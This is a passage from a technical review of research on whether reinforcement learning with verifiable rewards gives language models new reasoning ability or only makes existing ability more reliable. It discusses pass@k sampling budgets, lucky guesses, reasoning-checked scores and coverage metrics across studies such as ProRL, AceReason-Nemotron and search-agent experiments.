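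Prompting had a similar effect. In another of their comparisons, a base model solved 39.6% of GSM8K problems without worked examples in the prompt and 74.8% with them. After reinforcement learning it solved 76.0% without examples, so the examples alone produced almost the same improvement. The examples helped less on the harder MATH-500 problems, where accuracy rose from 36.0% to 45.2% with examples and to 61.4% with training. Either the examples are less effective than training at eliciting the same ability, or training added something on the harder problems.

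Du and colleagues tested the view most directly with a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They drew 64 samples from the base model for each of 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong with greedy decoding and the tuned model got right.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems. On average, nearly a quarter of its samples were correct, so it did not need many attempts to solve most of them, and greedy decoding had understated its ability. But the sample is small. Even if one in ten of the problems gained by training were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. GSM8K is also an easy benchmark, so it probably contains few problems that a mathematics model cannot solve at all.

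Du and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to all reinforcement learning. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

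## The view that training also adds ability

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent and all must be right, the model solves the problem with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem with probability 0.95^20, or about 36% of the time.

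Tuning can lead a model to often solve a whole problem it used to fail. Some researchers see this as a gain in reliability, because the model could already carry out every step, while others call it new ability, because the model did not solve the whole problem before. Which description fits better depends on how many samples one allows per problem.

| Samples | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
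|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 100% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | 100% |

Researchers rarely draw many more than 10,000 samples per problem, and at that budget the starting checkpoint would almost certainly look incapable. With five million samples, it would look as capable as the tuned model. With unlimited samples, the comparison would be meaningless, because almost any answer would eventually appear.

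A claim that a model can't solve a problem should therefore state how many samples were drawn. If n independent samples all fail, the success probability per sample could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 4.6% after 64 failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.04% after 8,192.

The experiments behind this view used verifiable rewards, in one case combined with SFT. None of them tests preference tuning.

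### Training on single steps

Wang and colleagues tested the compounding argument directly in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They invented four kinds of symbolic calculation so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one, the model combines two three-letter strings by adding the alphabet positions of corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB.

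Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters, most of them already instruction-tuned, for 100 steps of GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems. Before and after training, they drew 128 samples for each of 800 test problems, which chained together two to five operations.

Of the test problems that a starting checkpoint never solved, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and this group averaged about 60%. Luck can't explain the change, because a problem with a true success rate of 2.3% might well show no successes in 128 samples but would almost never show the 16 needed to reach 12.5%. The models had also never trained on a chained problem. Consistent with the compounding argument, accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on their separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

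A larger sampling budget could still have changed the classification. Wang and colleagues give the example of a five-step problem where accuracy on each step rises from 30% to 70%, which raises the success rate from 0.24% to 16.8%. They classify the initial 0.24% as inability because it is below 2.3%. But with 1,024 samples, a model with that success rate would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may teach no new knowledge, so their disagreement with the reliability view is partly about whether carrying out a long chain of known steps counts as an ability of its own.

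Some of the improvement may also have come from learning the notation. The average reward started near zero even on the single-step training problems, and the grader required an exact match.

Training also made the Llama and Gemma models less accurate on some operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly avoided this. Step accuracies multiply along a chain, so if accuracy on one step falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the success rate of every chain that contains the step falls by two thirds, however good the other steps are.

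Du and colleagues' results mostly support the reliability view, but they found a limit to it when they examined the model's internal features. They identified a small set of features involved in arithmetic reasoning and showed that removing them substantially reduced accuracy. Adding the same features to the starting checkpoint, however, recovered only a small part of the gain from RLVR. Strengthening features the model already had was therefore not enough to reproduce the full gain, at least with this fairly crude intervention.

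### Prolonged training

ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is a training method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. They argued that longer RLVR training can substantially expand a model's ability, except in specialised domains where the starting checkpoint is already well trained.

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its second version trained the model for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep the model exploring, the method skips problems whose samples are all correct or all wrong, and its limits on update size leave more room to raise a token's probability than to lower it. It also periodically resets the reference model for the KL penalty, so that the penalty does not keep pulling the model back to where it started.

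Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested it with far more samples and found more losses than gains. Of the second version's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues also tested the first version on puzzles that its developers had highlighted as hard for the starting checkpoint. Each cell in the table gives the starting checkpoint's coverage, then ProRL's.

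| Puzzle | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 48% / 100% | 100% / 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring a 20-vertex graph | 0% / 88% | 41% / 100% | 90% / 100% (4,096) |
| Transforming a row of digits | 1% / 4% | 46% / 58% | 57% / 68% (2,048) |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2% / 10% | 25% / 37% | 35% / 49% (16,384) |

The starting checkpoint solved about half of the dice puzzles within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192, so stopping at 1,024 would have made half of them seem beyond its ability. On graph colouring, ProRL's lead was also disappearing by the end of the test.

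ProRL's widening lead on Boxnet is compatible with a model that finds the same answers as the starting checkpoint in about 1/32 as many attempts. The lead grew from 7 points with one attempt to 15 with 16,384, the most tested, which makes Boxnet look like the best evidence for new ability. But ProRL's coverage with 8, 32 and 512 attempts was 21.0%, 25.8% and 34.3%, and the starting checkpoint reached 20.9%, 25.3% and 34.5% with 32 times as many attempts (256, 1,024 and 16,384). If that ratio continued to hold, the starting checkpoint would match ProRL's best score after about half a million attempts.

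Formatting also complicates the comparison. ProRL had trained on this collection of puzzles and had generally learned the format the checker required, while the starting checkpoint often wrote a fraction or a list in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker accept more forms before measuring coverage, so their results are not directly comparable with ProRL's original scores. They suggest that the remaining leads may come from better formatting or, as in the compounding argument, from training that helped the model combine steps it could already do some of the time.

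In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that ProRL's performance levelled off after about 3,000 training steps and that mathematics scores then declined. When they continued training from the same checkpoint with 512 samples per problem instead of ProRL's 16, the model started to improve again. They conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from drawing too few samples in training.

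To explain this, they analyse a single update to a model that answers with one token. Rewarding the correct answers in the sample raises the total probability of correct answers, and so does penalising the wrong ones. But when rewards outweigh penalties, the update lowers the probability of every answer missing from the sample, including correct ones. A correct answer with a probability of 0.01 has an 85% chance of being missing from a sample of 16 answers, but only a 0.6% chance of being missing from a sample of 512.

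In simulations with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, training with small groups of samples made some correct tokens less likely, but training with very large groups did not. The analysis leaves out interference between problems, which may be a major cause of lost coverage. A model that is more accurate after training with 512 samples may still not be able to solve more problems at large k.

### A disputed lead in programming

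*AceReason-Nemotron* reports a stronger result at large k. Its developers trained two distilled models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench v6 because its thorough tests make it unlikely that a program will pass by luck. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, addresses guessing by also requiring correct reasoning. The tuned model scored about 10 points higher than its starting checkpoint at every k up to 1,024, and the two curves showed no sign of converging.

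Wu and colleagues found no such lead. They gave both models 2,048 attempts at each of 131 LiveCodeBench v6 problems. The starting checkpoint solved 64.1% and the tuned model 63.4%, with one problem gained and two lost. On the larger v5 set, they solved 62.8% and 62.5%, respectively.

The extra samples are unlikely to account for the whole disagreement. If a problem has success probability p, going from k to 2k samples raises its pass@k by x − x², where x = (1 − p)^k. This gain is at most 0.25. For coverage to rise by 10 points when k doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, at least 40% of the problems would have to gain close to that maximum, which requires success probabilities of about one in 1,500. It is unlikely that 40% of the problems fall in such a narrow range. Both evaluations used the same temperature, top-p and maximum answer length, so they probably differed in their problems, prompts or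 grading. Until someone finds the cause, the 10-point lead is not secure evidence of new ability.

A lasting lead would also be weaker evidence that RLVR adds ability because the starting checkpoint was a distilled model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can itself raise coverage, so this model may have learned methods from DeepSeek-R1 that it rarely managed to use. If RLVR made those methods reliable, the tuned model could solve problems far beyond the original base model's reach, even though RLVR had added little to what the model learned from DeepSeek-R1.

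### Agents that use a search tool

In the comparisons so far, the model writes each answer in one go, with no new information along the way. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can search for information before they answer. It introduces PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction with the search tool. With T = 0, this is the same as ordinary pass@k.

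More attempts can't substitute for a higher T. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model may have to search for the director's name and then search for that person. With T = 1, it can't carry out this plan in any attempt, because separate attempts don't share what they find. It could succeed only by guessing or by already knowing part of the answer. With T = 2, it can do both searches in one attempt.

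Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. Half the questions needed two independent searches, and half needed a second search that depended on the first. They rewarded exactly correct answers. They also trained a separate copy with SFT on example searches and answers for the same questions. They gave each version 64 attempts at 100 new questions of each kind, with up to five rounds of interaction. As a control, they included 100 mathematics problems without the search tool.

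| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Starting checkpoint | After GRPO | After SFT | Gained and lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On questions with dependent searches, the starting checkpoint scored slightly higher than the GRPO model with one attempt (36.3% to 33.5%). The curves crossed at around k = 4, and the GRPO model was 4 points ahead at k = 64. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that GRPO added ability.

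The evidence for this conclusion is weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split 5 to 1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time. A variant of the training with a small bonus for retrieving unfamiliar paragraphs gained four questions and lost three. Zhai and colleagues also describe the expansion as specific to dependent searches, but the gains and losses were identical on independent ones. The comparison with SFT is stronger evidence. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

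More attempts could also reverse the result. The starting checkpoint could fail a question 64 times and still have a success rate of several percent on it. Zhai and colleagues formally define a model's capabilities by what it could solve with unlimited attempts, but by that definition both models could solve almost anything.

Their explanation of the gains is close to the reliability view. They think GRPO shifted probability towards strategies the starting checkpoint already had, particularly better ways of using the retrieved text. Both models benefited from a second round of interaction but hardly from a third, so GRPO did not teach the model to carry out longer searches.

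GRPO preserved variety in the model's searches, which may be why coverage did not fall. In 64 attempts at a question with dependent searches, the starting checkpoint used an average of 40.1 different sequences of search queries, the GRPO model 45.5 and the SFT model 14.7. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, SFT broadened coverage and reinforcement learning narrowed it. The SFT data may explain the difference. Zhai and colleagues built their 200 SFT examples from annotations of the relevant facts, and the model seems to have learned a narrow style of searching from those examples.

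### Adding worked examples at the edge of ability

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a few solutions from a teacher model to let GRPO learn from problems that the model would otherwise never solve in training. They first drew 256 samples for each training problem to measure its difficulty for the model. They then fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts or not at all. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated the whole cycle, including the sampling, three times.

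Fine-tuning on a few examples can matter a great deal if it lets the model succeed during later training with GRPO. If fine-tuning raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight samples contains a correct answer rises from 0.8% to 34%. GRPO can then raise the success rate further.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one base model, instruction-tuned models and a distilled model. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across MATH500 and two years of the AIME, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. With each model's results counted separately, the starting checkpoints failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these and lost 38 that the starting checkpoints had solved. They gained about six problems for each one they lost, whereas ProRL lost more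 than three for each one it gained.

Supporters of the reliability view can reply that training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, which they already accept can add ability. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting checkpoint and ordinary RLVR, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so the results do not separate the effects of the two stages. Their experiment supports the claim that a training process that includes RLVR can expand coverage, which is weaker than the claim that RLVR does so by itself.

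The starting scores are also a problem. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had a pass@1 of only 15.2% on MATH500 before training. *AceReason-Nemotron* lists a score of 92.8% for an older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Such a large gap probably comes from the evaluation, for example from a limit on answer length that cut off long reasoning. In that case, training on the teacher's solutions, which had to end with a boxed final answer, could have raised the scores by teaching the model to finish its answers properly.

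Ordinary RLVR also had very uneven effects in these experiments. It lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 24.4 points on the 2025 AIME, slightly more than the curriculum did, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 18.2 points on MATH500.

### When training expands coverage

Training length alone does not explain whether coverage grows or shrinks. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run from ProRL's starting checkpoint for 300 steps. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems at k = 256 and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and coverage had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. ProRL trained for much longer, yet its first version lost only 3.4 points on the same benchmark, though this was measured at k = 8,192. ProRL's more varied tasks and its measures to maintain exploration may therefore matter more than the number of steps.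 Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of samples per problem also matters.

Coverage can expand only if the starting checkpoint leaves some problems unsolved. ProRL's starting checkpoint solved 99.6% of MATH500 with 8,192 attempts, so almost no new problems were available there. The training problems also have to be hard enough for the model to learn from, but not so hard that every sample fails. At one stage of the *AceReason-Nemotron* training, using only the 2,200 problems that the model solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts gave 65.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 63.3% for the full set of 49,000. These single-answer scores are only indirect evidence about coverage. Wang and colleagues' experiment also suggests that training problems can be easier than the target problems if they contain the same steps.

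The number of steps in a problem has the clearest theoretical effect. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% makes success on a one-step problem only 1.06 times as likely, but it nearly triples the success rate on a twenty-step problem, from 12% to 36%. This may help explain why Du and colleagues found no sign of new ability on GSM8K, whose problems are short. Longer problems are more likely to produce a gap that no practical number of samples can close.

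Tool use is a plausible fourth condition, because a tool can supply information the model never learned. But both models in a fair comparison have the tool, so any added ability has to come from using it better. Zhai and colleagues' evidence for better use is a net gain of four questions out of 100 on each kind of search, from one model that searched ten paragraphs per question.

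## The view that one success in many samples proves little

The disagreements over ProRL and search agents depend on what models did in dozens to thousands of attempts at each problem. Some researchers doubt that one correct answer among so many attempts is evidence of ability, because a model can guess a short answer or reach it through nonsensical reasoning. If such answers explain the starting checkpoint's lead at large k, tuning may have removed little of value. The evidence comes from verifiable-reward training and from fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

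### Unlimited attempts

Brown and colleagues point out that a language model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples if it gave some probability to every text. In the formula for pass@k, (1 − p)^k approaches zero as k grows unless p is exactly 0.

The argument applies even to a model that has learned nothing. If an untrained model picks uniformly among 100,000 tokens, it writes a particular 20-token solution with probability 10^−100. It would need about 7 × 10^99 samples for a better-than-even chance of success, which is more than any computer could draw. With unlimited k, however, the untrained model has the same coverage as the best mathematical model.

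Like any claim that a model can't solve a problem, a crossover between the two models' pass@k curves is meaningful only for a given number of samples. If the starting checkpoint overtakes the tuned model at k = 200, it has an advantage for people who can draw several hundred samples, but the advantage disappears at larger k as both curves approach 1.

Nucleus sampling makes some solutions impossible to sample at any k, but this limit is not very meaningful because it depends on the evaluator's settings. Raising top-p from 0.95 to 0.99 could change coverage at unlimited k without any change to the model.

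Coverage at a practical budget still has meaning. A model that solves a problem within 1,000 samples probably has a success rate far above 10^−100. But interpreting that success requires knowing how often luck alone would produce it within the same budget.

### Short answers and lucky guesses

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it is right at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of possible answers.

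| Possible answers | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 66% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 23% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the guessing program would solve about 19 of a year's 30 AIME problems. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B model solved 19 and its base model solved 23. Those totals alone are weak evidence that either model could do the mathematics.

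The table overstates the effect of luck because real models do not guess blindly on every attempt. If 5% of a model's samples amount to blind guesses among 1,000 answers, the model solves 5% of the problems by luck at k = 1,024. If half of its samples do, it solves 40% by luck.

Lucky guesses also tend to help the starting checkpoint more, because its wrong answers are usually more varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL training roughly halved the entropy of a model's final answers. A model that gives 300 different answers to a problem is more likely to include the right one by chance than a model that gives 20, even if neither can work it out. A crossover could therefore appear without any difference in mathematical ability.

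Brown and colleagues found, for example, that Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of their 128 MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. If the second figure measured latent capability, this tiny model would be capable of solving more than half of a set of competition problems.

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested that interpretation on the same problems in *Keep Guessing?*. They listed the answers in the MATH training set from most to least common and submitted the same list for every test problem. The first 1,000 entries included the correct answer to 73% of the problems. This list, made without reading the questions, beat Pythia-160M with a tenth as many attempts. All eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list.

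Unlike a model, the list never repeats an answer, so a model could score below it and still solve some problems properly. Yona and colleagues therefore read ten correct answers from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model wrote equations unrelated to the problem but arrived at the right answer, 5 miles. The number 5 is also among the most common answers in the training set.

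Luck explains less of the coverage of stronger models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 samples. Ten samples from the model followed by 990 entries from the list solved 91%, so replacing 990 samples with blind guesses lowered coverage by only six points. Yona and colleagues suspect that models either know an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. The comparison doesn't prove this, since Llama may have reasoned its way to answers that the list contained by chance.

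The GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues checked by hand are some evidence that a Llama model did reason, though on easier problems. They include 15 solutions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were marked correct, all to problems it solved at most 10% of the time. The reasoning was valid in 11 and invalid in one. The other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 samples, so the weaker model got credit for that problem and the stronger one did not.

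Guessing can also produce correct answers to factual questions. Yona and colleagues ran the same test on questions about people, places and works, with a separate list of answers for each type of question. With enough attempts, guessing from the lists scored higher than all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did best on types of question with few possible answers, such as the position an athlete plays, which had 52 distinct answers in the training set. The models did better on types with thousands of answers. One correct answer in 128 samples is therefore much better evidence that a model has learned an author's birthplace than that it has learned a footballer's position.

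To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues divide the model's lead over the list by the largest possible lead. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, this gives (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 0.89. The correction requires a list of plausible answers, which nobody can write for programs or proofs.

Other researchers use a smaller k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stops at 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to produce a correct answer and blur the differences between models. This limit makes a correct blind guess unlikely when the answer is one of 1,000 numbers, but not when it is one of four options. It can also hide a loss of coverage, since the base model often overtakes the tuned model only when k is in the hundreds.

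### Tests that are hard to pass by luck

The Pythia models that did so well on MATH solved nothing on CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models had seen less code in training than Llama and Gemma. The type of answer probably matters too, because a working program is much longer than a number and has to give the right output on many inputs. Even if each test required only a yes or no, a program that answered at random would pass 20 tests about once in a million attempts.

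Proof checkers leave even less room for luck, because they check every step. If a checker accepts one proof out of 10,000 attempts, the theorem is proved, and the 9,999 failures only add to the compute used.

Lucky guesses at the final answer can't explain the crossovers in programming reported by Yue and colleagues and by Wang, Cassano and colleagues, although memorised solutions might.

However, unit tests accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* identifies the false acceptances as a limit on what repeated sampling can achieve. Brown and colleagues found false rejections when they ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of the tests accept only one of several valid outputs, so a model has to write a correct program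 that also happens to produce the expected output. Extra samples make this more likely even if the model is no better at programming.

### Requiring correct reasoning

For mathematics, one remedy is to count a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the standard pass@k estimator and calls the resulting score CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. If 5 of 100 samples have the correct answer and only one of those also has correct reasoning, pass@20 is 0.68 and CoT-Pass@20 is 0.20.

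Checking thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues used a grader, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The grader looked for missing steps and for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, then decided whether the reasoning was sound. It checked each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report the score under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, most or all of its checks are positive.

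Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with verifiable rewards, on five mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the tuned model and in places overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With CoT-Pass@K, the tuned model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's reasoning and that ordinary pass@k hid the improvement.

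Two examples show how a base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem concerns all rhombuses with corners on a certain hyperbola. The base model treated the rhombus as a square without justification and still got the correct answer of 480. In a problem about a tetrahedron, it wrote an incorrect volume formula, never finished the calculation and then gave the correct answer of 104.

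The second example looks more like memory than luck, since the model may have seen the 2024 problems and their answers in pretraining. This would fit the larger gap between the models on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the base model's training data ended. Like a lucky guess, a recalled answer is not evidence of reasoning, but the guessing calculation doesn't account for recall.

The reversal did not appear on all five benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts, so training made less difference. On Minerva, the tuned model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, since the model was trained on math problems with integer answers. The evidence for a reversal therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems.

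Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect sounder reasoning after training. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the correct answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, although its reward depends only on the answer. They prove that, in large groups, the average advantage is positive for sound solutions and negative for unsound ones whenever sound reasoning is more likely to give the correct answer.

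The theorem describes the average update on training questions and does not account for interference between problems. A correct answer reached by luck still earns as much reward as one reached by sound reasoning. In the researchers' training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the beginning. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws.

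Using a model as the grader brings back some of the problems that CoT-Pass@K was meant to solve. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer to a problem in 2% of its samples, always through faulty reasoning, and the grader wrongly accepts 5% of those solutions. One sample in 1,000 then passes, and CoT-Pass@1024 is 64%, the same as for blind guessing on the AIME. Requiring a solution to pass all three checks would reduce this to 0.3% if the grader's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

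Mistakes of this kind probably raise the base model's score more than the tuned model's, so they can't explain the tuned model's lead. Wrongly rejected solutions could explain it, because the grader counts missing steps as errors and a base model may write a valid solution that skips some. Wen and colleagues checked some of the grader's decisions by hand, but they concentrated on flawed solutions from the base model. Their checks therefore help to show that the grader's rejections can be right, but they don't measure how often it rejects a sound solution. Yue and colleagues read solutions themselves and found at least one sound base-model solution to most of the few hard problems they checked.

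### Variety among correct answers

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, that pass@k doesn't measure the variety of a model's solutions. It depends only on the success probability p, so it can't distinguish a model that repeats one correct solution from an equally accurate model that writes a new one each time. Researchers nonetheless often take a high pass@k at large k as a sign that tuning has preserved this variety.

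The study, from October 2026, tests whether this matters in practice. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in three ways on 1,500 GSM8K problems that it had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The first method was GRPO without a KL penalty. The second was rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model draws eight answers per problem and trains on the shortest correct one. The third was RFT with a KL penalty. They ran each method three times and tested the resulting models on 100 new GSM8K problems, with 32 samples per problem.

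| Method | Change in token entropy | Change in distinct answers per problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | +0.028 | +0.56 | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| RFT with KL penalty | +0.032 | +0.52 | 57.4% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | −0.055 | −1.30 | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% |

In every run, GRPO made the model's output less varied and RFT made it more varied. GRPO scored clearly higher than RFT on pass@1, but there was no clear difference between them on pass@8 or pass@32. Someone who looked only at those last two measures would have missed these opposite effects.

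As in Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, much of the difference in distinct answers comes from accuracy, since a more accurate model gives fewer different wrong answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers from each model, the gap shrank to between 2% and 3%. A clearer difference remained among correct solutions, where the share of distinct three-word sequences was 15% lower for GRPO than for RFT, and 14% lower after the researchers cut the solutions to the same length. However, this measures variety of wording, and two solutions can describe the same method in different words.

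The similar scores at larger k are also less conclusive than they look in the table. Pass@32 is around 97%, which leaves almost no room for the scores to differ, and the experiment could have missed a true difference of two or three points. Rath and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, where every version scored below 67% even with 16 samples. GRPO was ahead of RFT with one or two samples, but with four or more the difference was too small to detect.

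On these harder problems, the starting checkpoint scored higher than all three trained models at every k. RFT was worse by 3 to 3.5 points with up to four samples, more than chance would explain. GRPO was 0.7 points behind at k = 1 and 3.7 points behind at k = 16, but both differences were within the margin of error. GRPO therefore led RFT on hard problems only because its score fell less. On GSM8K and the easier MATH-500 problems, however, GRPO improved on the starting checkpoint's pass@1. Comparing trained models only with one another would not show whether GRPO had improved on the starting checkpoint or just declined less than RFT.

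The experiment was small, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 187 steps per run. A logging error destroyed the GSM8K samples from one run of each method, so the results on correct solutions come from two runs. RFT and GRPO also differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate which difference changed the diversity. It used at most 32 samples per problem, so its results don't cover the hundreds or thousands of attempts at which many crossovers appear.

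### Scores that require more than one success

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, a score that ignores rare successes by counting only the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's Cover@τ falls from 100% at τ = 0.2 to 0% at τ = 0.8, while B's is 50% at both.

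Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at threshold τ. At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 100, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.045, and at k = 1,024 it falls on thresholds below 0.0045.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several versions trained with verifiable rewards on generated probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The starting checkpoint solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a harder set of similar problems, it led the trained models at large k and at success-rate thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply once the threshold reached 0.025. Most of its lead came from problems it solved less than once in 40 attempts.

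The choice of threshold can also change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems at τ = 0.2, GRPO scored 66.0% and KL-Cov, a method that limits entropy loss, scored 62.0%. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov scored higher, with 56.3% to GRPO's 48.7%.

Cover@τ leaves out the rare successes that claims about latent capability are about. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 15%, Cover@0.2 doesn't change. The right threshold also depends on the problem, since 0.2 excludes blind guessing among 30 possible answers but not between yes and no. The score checks only final answers, so a model that repeatedly reaches the right one through bad reasoning gets full credit. A related score, G-Pass@k, requires a set share of k samples to be correct. Its strictest case, pass^k, requires all of them to be correct.

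Crossovers in pass@k also appear in Cover@τ. *Beyond Pass@k* proves that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high at every k. If two pass@k curves cross, each model must therefore be ahead at some threshold. Cover@τ shows how reliable each model is on the problems that give it the lead, but readers must still decide how much reliability an ability requires.

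Other proposals address Rath and colleagues' objection by counting distinct correct solutions. *QUATRO* (2026) introduces UCC@k, the expected number of distinct correct solutions among k samples. To calculate it, correct solutions with similar text are grouped, the pass@k formula is applied to each group, and the results are added. If 10 of 100 samples are correct, pass@10 is 0.67 regardless of how much the correct solutions differ. UCC@10 is also 0.67 if all ten fall into one group, but it is 1.0 if each forms its own group.

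The two scores can differ widely. In the *QUATRO* experiments, GRPO and another reinforcement-learning method, GPG, had almost the same average pass@256 over six mathematics benchmarks, 64.4% and 64.3%. On MATH500, however, GRPO produced an average of 16 distinct correct solutions per problem in 256 samples, GPG produced 73, and the paper's proposed method produced 97. Few competition problems can have 97 different methods of solution, so many of the solutions counted as distinct must be rewordings of the same method.

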